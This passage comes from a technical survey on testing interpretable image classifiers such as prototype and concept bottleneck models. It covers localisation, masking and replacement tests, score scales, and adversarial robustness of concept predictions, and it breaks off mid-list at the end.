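- Rank change is the number of places the prototype moves when all prototypes are sorted by similarity.

Activation and rank can disagree, much as distance and rank correlation did in the earlier fog example. Schlinge and colleagues observed a disagreement in the opposite direction in PIP-Net, a prototype model trained to assign the same prototypes to two altered views of an image. The prototypes' ranks fluctuated more than their similarity scores, probably because the five strongest prototypes had nearly equal scores.

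The suite applies all its alterations to the image together, at mild settings: brightness, contrast and saturation up by 12.5%, a hue shift of 0.05, 5% noise, JPEG compression at quality 90, and a blur over 3 by 3 pixels. This gives one convenient test, but a poor result can't be traced to any one alteration. The researchers had trained all the models on images with altered colour and lighting, so the test does not cover unfamiliar damage.

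PIP-Net was the most robust of the three designs in both location and activation, as we would expect from its training. In ProtoPool, a model whose classes share prototypes, the peaks of the similarity maps moved a lot while the broader pattern stayed roughly in place. This can easily happen when two cells are almost tied, so whole maps should be compared as well as peaks. The suite does this by marking every cell above half of each map's range and measuring the overlap between the two sets.

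All the models in the comparison used a 7-by-7 grid, although PIP-Net's designers used 28 by 28. A move of one cell is 32 pixels on a 7-by-7 grid and 8 pixels on a 28-by-28 grid, so raw location changes are comparable only between models with the same grid. The suite's "consistency" score is also not comparable with Huang and colleagues' score, because the suite's score averages over body parts and has no 80% threshold.

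Schlinge and colleagues also test the highlighting itself. They draw a box around the most relevant 5% of pixels for a prototype and add faint noise to everything outside it. If the box contains all the evidence, the prototype's similarity and peak should not change. This check is easy to run before trusting any of the locations above.

### Why a stable location under noise says little about occlusion

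Noise of this kind usually leaves every body part in view, so a prototype that was on the beak should stay there. Once a patch covers the beak, a beak prototype has no correct location, but there is still a peak because some cell always has the highest value, even if all the values are low.

The stability score rewards the wrong behaviour under occlusion. It is calculated from the dataset's body-part annotations, which don't change when the evaluator adds a grey patch. If the patch covers the beak, a prototype whose peak stays on the patch keeps the same list of parts and counts as perfectly stable, while one whose peak moves away because the beak is hidden counts as unstable. A high stability score under noise is therefore no evidence of good behaviour under occlusion, and calculating the score on covered photographs would be even more misleading.

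A better procedure is to compare locations only for concepts whose parts are still visible and whose scores still pass the threshold, and to report the share of concepts excluded. When a part is hidden, the useful measurement is the drop in its concept's score.

### How the head comes to stand in for other parts

The CUB audit by Saralajew and colleagues tested where a model based on BagNet-33 located concepts in clean photographs. They trained one version on class-level labels and another on labels for each photograph. Every peak can be traced to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so if "striped wing" peaks on the head, the evidence came from the head. The table gives PCK at $\alpha = 0.15$.

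| Body region | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All concepts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With class-level labels, the model mostly detected concepts of the body, wings and tail on the head. This happens because the model is trained without the keypoints, using only the label for the whole photograph. Its score for a concept is the highest value over all patches, so training favours whichever patch best predicts the label. With class-level labels, that can be any patch that indicates the species, and the head indicates the species very well.

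Suppose a patch on the wing predicts the "striped wing" label correctly 85% of the time, and a patch on the head predicts it correctly 95% of the time. The wing patch is less accurate because the wing is sometimes folded or out of view, so the model will learn to rely on the head. Instance-level labels reduce the head's advantage, because the head can't show whether the stripes are visible in a given photograph. The audit's occlusion tests suggest the same shortcut.

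The bird's anatomy somewhat exaggerates the contrast between head and body. The keypoints for the beak, forehead, crown, eyes, nape and throat are close together, so a crown concept that peaks on the forehead is probably still within 34 pixels of the right place. The back and belly are larger, so a peak on the body can be too far from the keypoint to count. This inflates the head figure (0.80) relative to the body figure (0.18), but it can't explain why the body figure more than doubles when only the labels change.

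A stricter test takes pairs of concepts that share a description, such as "yellow wing" and "yellow breast", and checks whether the peak for one is closer to its own part than to the other. Guessing would be right half the time. The model trained on class-level labels was right in 51.9% of cases and the model trained on better labels in 56.9%, so the better labels reduced the confusion only slightly. They also made head concepts harder to locate, which is a drawback because the evidence for those concepts should be at the head.

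The audit did not repeat these measurements on damaged photographs, but its results still matter for stability. A wing concept that the model detects on the head can stay active after the wing is damaged. An evaluator can find such concepts in advance by calculating each concept's PCK on clean images.

### What it costs to force the evidence to be local

If wide receptive fields let a concept's score depend on the whole bird, shrinking them should help. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same design on four networks, all with class-level labels. The last column shows the accuracy of a simple linear classifier predicting the species from the concept scores alone.

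| Network | Patch behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Smaller patches removed most of the species information from the scores, but they also lowered concept accuracy. A patch of 9 by 9 pixels covers less than 0.2% of the image. It can show that something is red, but not that a beak is curved or a wing is striped. Saralajew and colleagues chose 33 pixels as the smallest patch size that still predicted concepts reliably.

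ResNet50 and BagNet-33 both exceed the accuracy of about 82% expected from a model that reports only what each photograph shows, so part of the drop from 95.8% to 90.4% may reflect the loss of a shortcut rather than worse recognition of visible concepts. BagNet-9 scores below 82%, which suggests that it misses visible concepts. Repeating the comparison with instance-level labels would help separate the two effects.

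Using small patches also doesn't stop training from making the scores worse at detecting the concepts they are named after. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the BagNet-33 model on species and concepts together, species accuracy from the scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, even though each score still came from a single small patch.

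## Testing whether a concept depends on its visible evidence

A concept's score and location can stay stable under mild noise even if the concept does not depend on the part it is named after. To test for that dependence, the evaluator masks the part and checks whether the score falls more than when the mask covers something else.

### The procedure, with two models worked through

For one concept, the test has five steps.

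1. Choose photographs in which the concept is present and visible, and in which the model's score for it passes the threshold. Instance-level labels are safer here than class-level ones. A score that starts near zero has no room to fall.
2. Mask the concept's own region, run the model again and record the score.
3. Mask several control regions, one at a time and with the same fill, and record the score each time.
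4. Calculate the target drop and the target-control contrast.
5. Average both over the photographs, and report each concept separately before combining concepts.

Let $c(x)$ be the score on the clean photograph, $c(x_T)$ the score under the target mask, and $c(x_1),\dots,c(x_m)$ the scores under $m$ control masks. Then

$$\text{target drop} = c(x)-c(x_T), \qquad \text{control drop} = c(x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c(x_i),$$

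$$\text{contrast} = \text{target drop}-\text{control drop} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c(x_i)-c(x_T).$$

The contrast equals the difference between the scores under the two kinds of mask, because the clean score cancels out. The table shows this difference for "curved beak" in two invented models, with random masks as controls.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 0.90 | 0.90 |
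| Beak masked | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Random region masked | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Target drop | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Control drop | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Target-control contrast | 0.02 | 0.62 |

Model N depends heavily on the beak. Covering the beak lowers its score by 0.70, while covering a random spot lowers it by 0.08, so 0.62 of the drop is specific to the beak. Model M's score barely changes under either mask, and more than half of its small drop when the beak is covered would have occurred wherever the patch went.

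Model M's contrast of 0.02 may still be statistically significant. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 0.10 across photographs, then 400 photographs give a standard error of 0.005, and 0.02 is four standard errors above zero. This would show that the beak affects the score, but the effect would be too small to justify the concept's name.

The control drop also corrects for a bias from the first step. Requiring a high clean score favours photographs on which the model happened to score the concept a little too high, so almost any alteration will lower the average score. This bias affects both the target and control drops, so subtracting the control drop from the target drop removes most of it. The evaluator has to keep the sign of every change, because some scores rise under a mask, and counting a rise as a drop or as zero makes random fluctuation look like dependence.

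### Why drops on different scales cannot be compared

A drop of 0.05 is small for a probability, but it could be most of the useful range for an image-text similarity. Probabilities have a further problem, because they become compressed near 0 and 1. Many networks first compute an unbounded score and then convert it to a probability $p$. The log-odds recover the unbounded score:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

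A very confident model can lose a lot of evidence while its displayed score barely moves. When a probability falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds drop from 99:1 to 19:1, and the log-odds fall by about 1.65, from 4.60 to 2.94. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 is also 0.04 in probability, but only 0.16 in log-odds.

The right scale depends on the question. A user sees a probability change of only 0.04, and a class predictor that multiplies probabilities by weights receives the same change. Log-odds better measure how strongly the concept detector responded, but they exaggerate differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is 2.30 in log-odds, and no user would notice it. Reporting both scales makes sense for models that output probabilities. Model M's contrast is 0.17 in log-odds and model N's is 2.90, so the two scales agree here.

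Another option is to report the fall as a percentage of the clean score. Russo and colleagues do this for class confidence after removing a concept from the image, alongside the change in log-odds. Their measure counts any rise in confidence as zero. If a meaningless mask raised confidence by 10% in half of the images and lowered it by 10% in the other half, the average drop would be 5%. Percentages are also hard to interpret unless a score of zero means there is no evidence for the concept. An image-text similarity might be 0.26 when a concept is present and 0.24 when it is absent, so removing all the evidence would still leave 92% of the score.

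Dividing the target drop by the gap between present and absent concepts avoids the problem with the zero. Suppose a model that outputs cosine similarities averages 0.60 on clean images with the concept and −0.10 on those without it. The gap is 0.70, so a target drop of 0.35 is half the gap. If a model that outputs probabilities averages 0.85 and 0.05, a drop of 0.04 is 5% of the gap. These percentages are easier to compare than the raw drops, but they become unstable if a model barely separates present from absent concepts, and they do not correct the compression of probabilities near 0 and 1.

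Using ranks also avoids the compression. The evaluator finds the share of concept-absent images that score lower than the masked image. If a masked beak still scores higher than 95% of the birds without curved beaks, the model still detects a curved beak. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves this share unchanged. However, a score that starts far above those of all the concept-absent images can fall substantially without changing the share.

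### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues tested whether concept scores depend on anything outside the local region. They defined three measures, which differ in how they change the image. In simplified notation, with $c_j(x)$ as the score for concept $j$, the first is locality leakage:

$$\max_{x'}\;|c_j(x')-c_j(x)|, \quad\text{where } x' \text{ equals } x \text{ inside the local region of } j.$$

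An algorithm searches for the pixels outside the region that move the score most. (This is separate from leakage of class information into concept scores.) The second measure, locality intervention, replaces the image with a real one from the dataset:

$$\max_{x'\in X}\;|c_j(x')-c_j(x)|, \quad\text{where } x' \text{ has the same label for } j \text{ as } x.$$

The third, locality masking, has two parts. Relevant masking is the absolute change in the score for $j$ when a mask covers the region of $j$. Irrelevant masking is the average absolute change in that score when masks cover the regions of other concepts that don't overlap the region of $j$. Raman and colleagues average all three measures over the concepts. A model that respects locality should have low leakage, intervention and irrelevant masking, but high relevant masking.

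Researchers measured leakage on synthetic images of squares and triangles, where the shape at one position gives no information about the others. Every convolutional model they trained reached perfect accuracy, yet pixels outside the concept's region could change the average score by at least 0.4, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The seven-layer networks still had leakage of 1.0 when the researchers held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant, so they attribute the effect mainly to depth. After training on adversarial images, leakage remained between 0.6 and 0.9.

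Leakage measures a worst case, because the search can use pixel patterns that no camera would produce. A leakage of 0.9 therefore does not mean that ordinary backgrounds change the score that much. Intervention uses only real images and was much lower. When training included half of the available concept combinations, it was 0.06 on the synthetic images with eight shapes and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO (photographs of everyday scenes). However, intervention is difficult to interpret on photographs. Two birds with curved beaks have different beaks, so part of the difference between their scores can legitimately come from the beak itself.

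Masking is the closest of the three to the procedure above. For CUB, Raman and colleagues used the large part masks described earlier. For COCO, they chose ten object types as concepts and masked each object's bounding box. The table gives their results.

| Dataset and model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
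| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

On CUB, masking the concept's own part had almost the same effect as masking another part. Raman and colleagues describe the gap for the CBM as 4.7%, which matches the table only if it is a relative difference, because the scores differ by 0.006.

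These figures average the size of the change over all concepts, regardless of direction, so they are not target drops. Most concepts are absent from any given bird, and their low scores have little room to fall. If 20 of 112 concepts were present and each fell by 0.5, while the others stayed the same, the figure for relevant masking would be only 0.089. Averaging over absent concepts could therefore explain why the values are small, but not why they are nearly equal. If both masks affected absent concepts equally, and the whole difference of 0.006 came from 20 present ones, the average difference for those 20 would still be only about 0.03.

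The researchers also broke the CUB results down by part, masking each part in turn and recording how much the scores for every part changed. If the scores were grounded, the largest changes would lie on the diagonal of the resulting grid, where the masked part and the scored part are the same. Neither black nor average-colour masks produced this pattern. For example, covering the belly with one of these masks changed the scores for the back by 0.10. This kind of grid is worth producing in any grounding test because it shows which parts affect the scores for other parts.

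The contrast is clearer on COCO, where masking an object changed the CBM's score for it by about one and a half times as much as masking a different object. One likely reason is that a bowl can appear with or without a spoon, whereas a bird's species determines most of its concepts. Objects such as bowls also have clearer boundaries than a bird's nape. However, a change of 0.095 under irrelevant masks suggests that the CBM also used other objects or that the mask itself disturbed it. The ProbCBM's scores changed by only 0.024 when their own objects were masked, so its ratio of three to one, the highest on COCO, is not enough to show that it is well grounded.

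Raman and colleagues suggest that CEMs and ProbCBMs respect locality better than the CBM, partly because their leakage on the two-shape images was 0.724 and 0.635, against 1.000 for the CBM. The small changes in the two models' scores under irrelevant masks on CUB don't support this, because the scores also barely changed under relevant masks. A detector that returned the same number for every image would score zero on both leakage and irrelevant masking.

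A separate study varied the mask size in case a mask left too much of the part visible. For tail colour and tail shape, the researchers took predictions that were at least 75% confident and masked circles around the tail with radii from 1% to 30% of the image width. Unlike in the main test, these circles could cover neighbouring parts. As expected, larger masks changed the scores more, but even the largest, which would have hidden almost all of the tail, did not make the predictions much less certain. The study had no control masks, but the changes were so small that controls were hardly needed.

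### Blurring body parts on CUB

In their masking test, Saralajew and colleagues kept the direction of each change and included only concepts labelled as present. They blurred each concept's body part, then repeated the blur over a random region and over an unrelated body part. They tested two models trained on class-level labels, the local BagNet-33 model from the previous section and a CEM. The fourth and sixth rows below are the target drops minus the published contrasts.

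| | Local model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Score range | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Image-concept pairs | 69,228 | 25,994 |
| Target drop | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Drop under random masks | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Target-random contrast | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Drop under unrelated-part masks | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Target-unrelated contrast | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted class changed after target mask | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the models use different score ranges, networks and image preparation, and the researchers tested them on different pairs. Saralajew and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the masks within each model.

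The local model looks well grounded when compared against random masks, since 81% of its target drop is specific to the part, but that share falls to 35% when the comparison masks cover other body parts. A random mask often lands on the background or on plumage that the model doesn't use, whereas a mask over another part may cover the region the model relies on. An evaluator who used only random masks would have missed this difference, so the test should include both controls.

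Drops in the local model's scores are easy to interpret because each score comes only from the best-matching patch. A mask that misses that patch can raise the score by creating a better match elsewhere, but it cannot lower it. If the score drops, the mask must have touched the patch that produced it. A CEM's features can depend on the whole image, so a drop in its score might only be a reaction to the blur.

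Masking head parts lowered the local model's target scores by 0.755, while masking other parts lowered them by only 0.135. We would expect this if the model finds many wing and body concepts on the head, as the location tests suggested. The overall drop of 0.437 averages two very different results, and it would be larger in a dataset with more head concepts even if the model were the same.

The CEM's target drop was only 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by almost as much. Compression of scores near 1 could be part of the reason. If a typical score fell from 0.99 to 0.956, its log-odds would fall by about 1.5, which is substantial. But blurring an unrelated part would lower the same score to 0.959, which is only 0.07 higher in log-odds. In this example, compression might hide a general reaction to blur, but it does not hide a specific reaction to blurring the concept's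 own part.

Even so, the CEM changed its predicted species after 19.4% of the target masks. These changes could plausibly have come through the concept vectors behind the displayed probabilities, although small shifts in many other concept scores could also have contributed. Saralajew and colleagues report class changes only for target masks, so it isn't clear how many of these changes would also have occurred if another part of the image had been blurred.

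The local model's 29.1% needs more caution. The researchers trained only the model's concept scores, not its final class layer, and measured species accuracy with a separate classifier fitted afterwards. They describe the 29.1% as changes in the model's own class prediction. If the untrained layer made that prediction, the figure is weak evidence about species recognition. The same applies to the breakdown by part, where the prediction changed in 49.4% of cases under head masks and 13.9% under other masks.

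Label-free CBMs appear similarly insensitive. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) deleted the region belonging to a concept. Saralajew and colleagues report that the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value. If absent concepts score zero, a score of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.80. If absent concepts score well above zero, the same percentage could mean that the model lost most of its evidence, as in the image-text example above. Raman and colleagues' nearly equal masking results for a label-free CBM make insensitivity the more likely explanation, but a control mask and the average score of absent concepts would show whether it is correct.

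Jeon and colleagues also found that models that were better at naming the right concepts weren't always better at locating them. VLG-CBM, a model trained with guidance from a vision-language model, had high precision: the concepts it used were often present in the image. But it located them relatively poorly, with an average overlap between predicted and reference regions of only 12% to 24% across four datasets. The label-free CBM located concepts better but was worse at using the ones that were present. A model with high precision therefore still needs a masking test.

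### Using many masks on each image

Testing a concept with a single target mask requires knowing where the concept is. ConceptSMILE, the superpixel method of Mollapour and colleagues, avoids this by applying many different masks and recording how far each concept's score drops. A second model, made of decision trees, then learns to predict these drops from the list of masked superpixels. This gives an estimate of which regions each concept depends on. The method also calculates a "faithfulness" score, the correlation between how strongly the masks affect a concept's relevant evidence and how much its score changes in either direction.

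Mollapour and colleagues tried this on 40 photographs of the retina, with about seven superpixels and 50 different masks per photograph. They audited two systems for detecting lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. One used MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, and the other asked a vision-language model about each concept. The vision-language model's faithfulness for vessels ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across the four datasets and was statistically significant on each. MedSAM's faithfulness was significant for only three of the twelve combinations of dataset and concept, and its highest correlation was 0.62, for lesions.

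The vessel result is weaker evidence of grounding than it looks. Vessels spread across most of the retina, so masking more of the photograph nearly always hides more vessels. A score that fell only because more of the image was black would also produce a strong correlation. Comparing masks of equal area that hide different lengths of vessel would separate the two explanations.

The audit also depends on its settings. The researchers tried two ways of measuring how close each masked image is to the original, which determines its weight. On one dataset, the vision-language model's regions for vessels agreed with the reference regions 55% of the time under one measure and 5% under the other, although the retina model and the photographs were the same. With seven superpixels, only 127 masks leave any of the image visible, so an evaluator could run them all and measure the effects directly, without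 fitting a second model. Fitting becomes worthwhile with finer superpixels, which small lesions probably require.

Deletion and insertion curves use a sequence of masks. For deletion, the evaluator ranks the regions by supposed importance, removes them one by one, starting with the most important, and plots the output at each step. If the ranking is right, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. For insertion, the evaluator starts with all regions removed and restores the most important first, so a good ranking gives a large area under the curve.

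*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) used such curves to test SEG-MIL-CBM on 3,000 CUB images. This model cuts the image into segments that match likely concepts, scores the concepts in each segment separately, and adds up the segments' weighted contributions to each class. The researchers removed a segment by setting its internal vector to zero, which avoids the edge that a black patch would create. The removal is incomplete because the zeroed segment still receives some weight when the model combines the segments.

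| Order of removal or restoration | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Same class with only the top segment | Class changed without the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ranking | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Random segments of similar area | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| Random segments | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |

The model's ranking beats random segments by 0.111 on deletion, but it beats segments of similar size by only 0.053. About half of its apparent advantage therefore came from choosing larger segments.

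These curves track the predicted class and don't test whether the named concepts are right. Eisenberg and colleagues found nearly the same curves when they ranked segments by the model's attention weights alone, without the concepts' contributions. They checked the names separately by matching them to CUB attributes. On a measure of how highly the correct attributes ranked, the model scored 18.4, compared with 17.1 for a control that attached names using attention and 11.2 for random attributes. So the model can be fairly good at finding the segments it relies on even if it describes them only slightly better than the control does.

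To test a concept in this way, the evaluator would plot the concept's score instead of the class score. Suppose "striped wing" scores 0.90 on the full image. Removing segments one at a time, starting with those nearest the wing, lowers the score to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. Removing segments of the same size elsewhere gives 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80. Including the full-image score, the averages are 0.45 for the first order and 0.86 for the second. The first removal near the wing causes most of the fall, so nearly all the evidence was in one segment. If the wing-first curve fell slowly and steadily, the model would be combining evidence from several segments, and a single target mask might miss some of them.

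### Replacing the evidence

Masking a feature always leaves a gap that the model has to process. Replacing the feature with another, such as the straight beak suggested earlier for the bird, avoids the gap. It also adds a second check, because the new feature's score should rise as the old one's falls.

*SUB* (2025) tests whether a concept depends on its visible evidence using synthetic images of birds in which one attribute has been swapped for another. The benchmark covers 33 attributes, 17 of which are among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn from CUB. It reports $S^+$, the share of images in which the model detects the new attribute, and $S^-$, the share in which it correctly does not predict the old one.

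Both figures are needed because a model can respond to a swap in four ways.

| New attribute | Old attribute | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Not detected | The model follows the visible evidence |
| Not detected | Still detected | The model relies on the rest of the bird |
| Not detected | Not detected | The swap removed support for the old attribute, but the new one was not convincing |
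| Detected | Still detected | The model uses both sources, or marks too many concepts as present |

Human annotators reached 94.0% on $S^+$ and 96.8% on $S^-$, so the new attributes were clearly visible. The CBMs reached up to 96.7% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB test images, but the best of them, a CEM, detected the new attribute only 45.7% of the time. High accuracy on familiar species did not carry over to new combinations of the same attributes.

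*SUB* reports that all the tested CBMs fell below the 50% expected from chance, but that figure assumes a coin toss for each concept, and most models mark far fewer than half of all concepts as present. A model that ignored the image and marked a random fifth of the concepts as present would score 20% on $S^+$ and 80% on $S^-$. An $S^+$ of 45.7% is therefore a poor result, but it doesn't show that the CEM ignored the new attribute. A fairer measure is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, which is 0 for both kinds of guessing and about 91 for the annotators. It also identifies models that do well on $S^-$ only because they rarely mark anything as present, which was common in the benchmark.

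A low $S^+$ could also arise because the models were trained on photographs but tested on synthetic images. To check this, the evaluator can generate birds the same way but keep their usual attributes. If a model detects "red wing" in 90% of generated birds from red-winged species but in only 45% of birds given red wings through a swap, the difference comes from the unfamiliar combination, not the image generator.

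## Comparing concept stability with prediction robustness

In a CBM, altering the image can change the predicted class only by changing the concept scores. But a model whose predictions survive noise can still have unstable concepts, even if its class predictor only adds up weighted scores.

### How a weighted sum separates the two

Suppose a model is choosing between species A and species B. Let $d_i$ be the weight of concept $i$ for species A minus its weight for species B. Leaving out constants, the margin between the species is

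$$m = \sum_i d_i c_i,$$

and the model predicts species A when $m$ is positive. If an alteration changes each score by $\Delta c_i$, the margin changes by $\sum_i d_i\,\Delta c_i$. Large changes in the scores can cancel in this sum, and a tiny change can matter if the margin was already close to zero.

The table shows both cases for an invented model with $m = 2c_1 + 2c_2 - 3c_3$ and an activity threshold of 0.5.

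| Image | Red wing | Red breast | Striped tail | Margin | Species | Active set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, clean | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.10 | A | Red wing |
| Photograph 1, noisy | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.10 | A | Red breast |
| Photograph 2, clean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.05 | A | All three |
| Photograph 2, noisy | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.01 | B | All three |

In photograph 1, "red wing" falls by 0.6 and "red breast" rises by 0.6. The two concepts have equal weights, so the changes cancel. The Jaccard similarity of the active sets is 0, but the margin does not change, so monitoring the model's confidence would not reveal the shift. In photograph 2, one score falls by 0.03 and the predicted species changes, while the active set stays the same.

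The smallest change in the scores that can reach the boundary between the species has length

$$\frac{m}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert = \sqrt{2^2+2^2+3^2} \approx 4.12$, so the distance is 0.51 for photograph 1 and 0.012 for photograph 2. The noise moved the scores of photograph 1 by 0.85, well over the 0.51 that could have changed the class, but in a direction that did not change it. A move of 0.51 in the most damaging direction lowers both red scores by 0.25 and raises "striped tail" by 0.37. At that point the predicted species is about to change, but the active set is still only "red wing".

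Real models allow more changes like the one in photograph 1. With 312 concepts and 15 classes, the class predictor depends on at most 14 independent combinations of the scores. The scores can therefore change in at least 298 independent directions without affecting the choice of class. A concept can also have no influence on a particular choice. In the two-species example at the start, "red wing" had a weight of 1 for both species, so its score could have changed from 0 to 1 without favouring either.

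### Four possible outcomes

An evaluator can sort altered images by whether the predicted class and the set of concepts stayed the same. This requires a rule for when the concepts count as unchanged, such as a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 with the clean image's concepts.

| | Concepts kept | Concepts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Class kept | The output is stable. This is the right result if the evidence is still readable, and a warning sign if the alteration hid it. | The prediction looks reliable but its stated reasons have changed. This is a fault under mild noise, and may be correct if the alteration hid some of the evidence. |
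| Class changed | The explanation gives no sign of the change. The image may be close to a boundary, small shifts may have added up, or the class may depend on information outside the scores. | The explanation changed along with the prediction. The user can see which concepts moved, although the new prediction may still be wrong. |

Accuracy under corruption combines the two cells in each row, and a concept stability score combines the two in each column, so the four cells can't be recovered from these two averages. If the class stays the same for 80% of images and the concepts stay the same for 80%, both could stay the same for anywhere from 60% to 80%. At 80%, the class and the concepts always change together, so a changed explanation warns the user about the prediction, but at 60% they never change together and a changed explanation gives no useful warning.

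The two averages can also improve together, as they did for the hyperbolic CBM under corruption. Even then, the evaluator needs the number of images in each cell to know whether the model's concepts stayed the same on the images where its predictions did.

### When the class prediction bypasses the scores

In a CEM, the class can change even if every displayed score stays the same. Suppose a concept's vector is a single number, 1.0 for "present" and 0 for "absent". If the displayed probability is 0.9, the class predictor receives 0.90. Blur then reduces the "present" value to 0.2 but leaves the displayed probability at 0.9, so the predictor receives 0.18. If its weight is 2, the concept's contribution falls from 1.80 to 0.36, which could easily change the class.

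Saralajew and colleagues define the bypass gap as the difference between a model's accuracy and that of a linear classifier given only the model's concept scores. The last column below shows the result when the classifier's only input is whether each concept is present or absent.

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from scores | Bypass gap | Accuracy from present/absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
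| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 points | 69.5% |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 points | 38.8% |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 points | 68.5% |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 points | 52.1% |

The gap for the CEM is about twice as large with instance-level labels as with class-level labels. Scores trained on class-level labels already contain much of the information needed to identify the species. With instance-level labels, the CEM stores more of that information in its vectors. Predictions from the active set alone are less than 39% accurate for the CEM trained on instance-level labels, so comparing only active sets checks a small part of what its prediction depends on.

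A linear classifier might be too weak to extract the information. To check, the researchers trained one on the CEM's concept vectors, and it reached 75.0% accuracy with class-level labels and 68.6% with instance-level labels, close to the CEM's own accuracy. A linear classifier can therefore use the vectors well, but a more flexible one might still extract more from the scores, so the gaps are best read as differences in what is easy to recover.

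The CBM's gap is a useful comparison because a CBM, by definition, has no second path. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the CBM may depend on something other than its concepts, but they also point out that its class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the linear classifier was fitted afterwards. If this difference in training can produce a gap of 3.6 points, it might also explain up to half of the CEM's 7.2 points. With instance-level labels, the CBM's gap is only 1.0 point, so the CEM's gap of 15.3 points is much stronger evidence of a bypass.

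This helps explain how the CEM's predicted species could change in almost a fifth of the blur tests while its concept scores hardly changed. For such a model, an evaluator should measure changes in the concept vectors as well as in the displayed scores.

### Two opposite claims about attacks

Researchers disagree about whether a concept bottleneck makes a classifier more or less robust to adversarial changes. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied attacks that alter the concepts but are hard to notice because the predicted class stays the same.

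The researchers ran the attacks on 500 test images from each dataset, leaving out images that the model had misclassified or whose concepts it had predicted poorly. Each attack aimed to remove active concepts, add absent ones, or do both. The table gives the results on CUB. "Hybrid" means the researchers trained the concept predictor alone for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half.

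| Model | Targeted concepts removed | New concepts, relative to the original number | Jaccard similarity after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 66% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential training | 56% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid training | 59% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Joint training with defence | 32% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid training with defence | 23% | 23% | 0.54 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.20 is low, since two random sets of 20 concepts would score about 0.10. An ordinary adversarial attack, which doesn't target the concepts, removed only 1% of them, so a standard robustness test could easily have missed the problem.

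The defence trains the model on slightly altered images that keep their original concept labels. Keeping the labels is reasonable because the alterations are too faint to hide any evidence, unlike a mask over a body part.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, probably because it encourages spurious links between concepts and classes. Their results for removing concepts support this, but their results for knee X-rays are mixed. When the attack tried to disrupt all the X-ray concepts at once, the concept values moved by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model but only 0.57 in the joint one.

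Rasheed and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about bottlenecks. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, CBMs stayed more accurate than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks, especially when trained sequentially. The proposed explanation is that the bottleneck filters out image variation that isn't needed to predict the class.

Both findings could be true of the same model. Sinha and colleagues held the class fixed and measured the concepts, while Rasheed and colleagues measured only the class. An image whose class stays the same while its concepts change is a failure by the first measure and a success by the second.

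*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) assumes that an attack will change the predicted concept probabilities and examines whether the class can still be correct. The paper also reports that an attack on one attribute can spread to others because the attribute detector has learned spurious correlations between them. Training on attacks against randomly chosen attributes reduced this spread. Protecting the class prediction makes sense for someone who needs the right class, but a user who reads the attributes as reasons for that prediction would still get the wrong reasons.

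### Altering images through a generator

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by testing a standard classifier and a CBM on the same altered images. They used an image generator, which turns a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a picture. An added layer in the generator represents each concept with two numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent".

This gave them two ways to alter a picture. Adding noise to the latent vector changes the whole picture gradually, and swapping the two numbers for a concept switches that concept on or off before the generator draws the picture. They measured three things:

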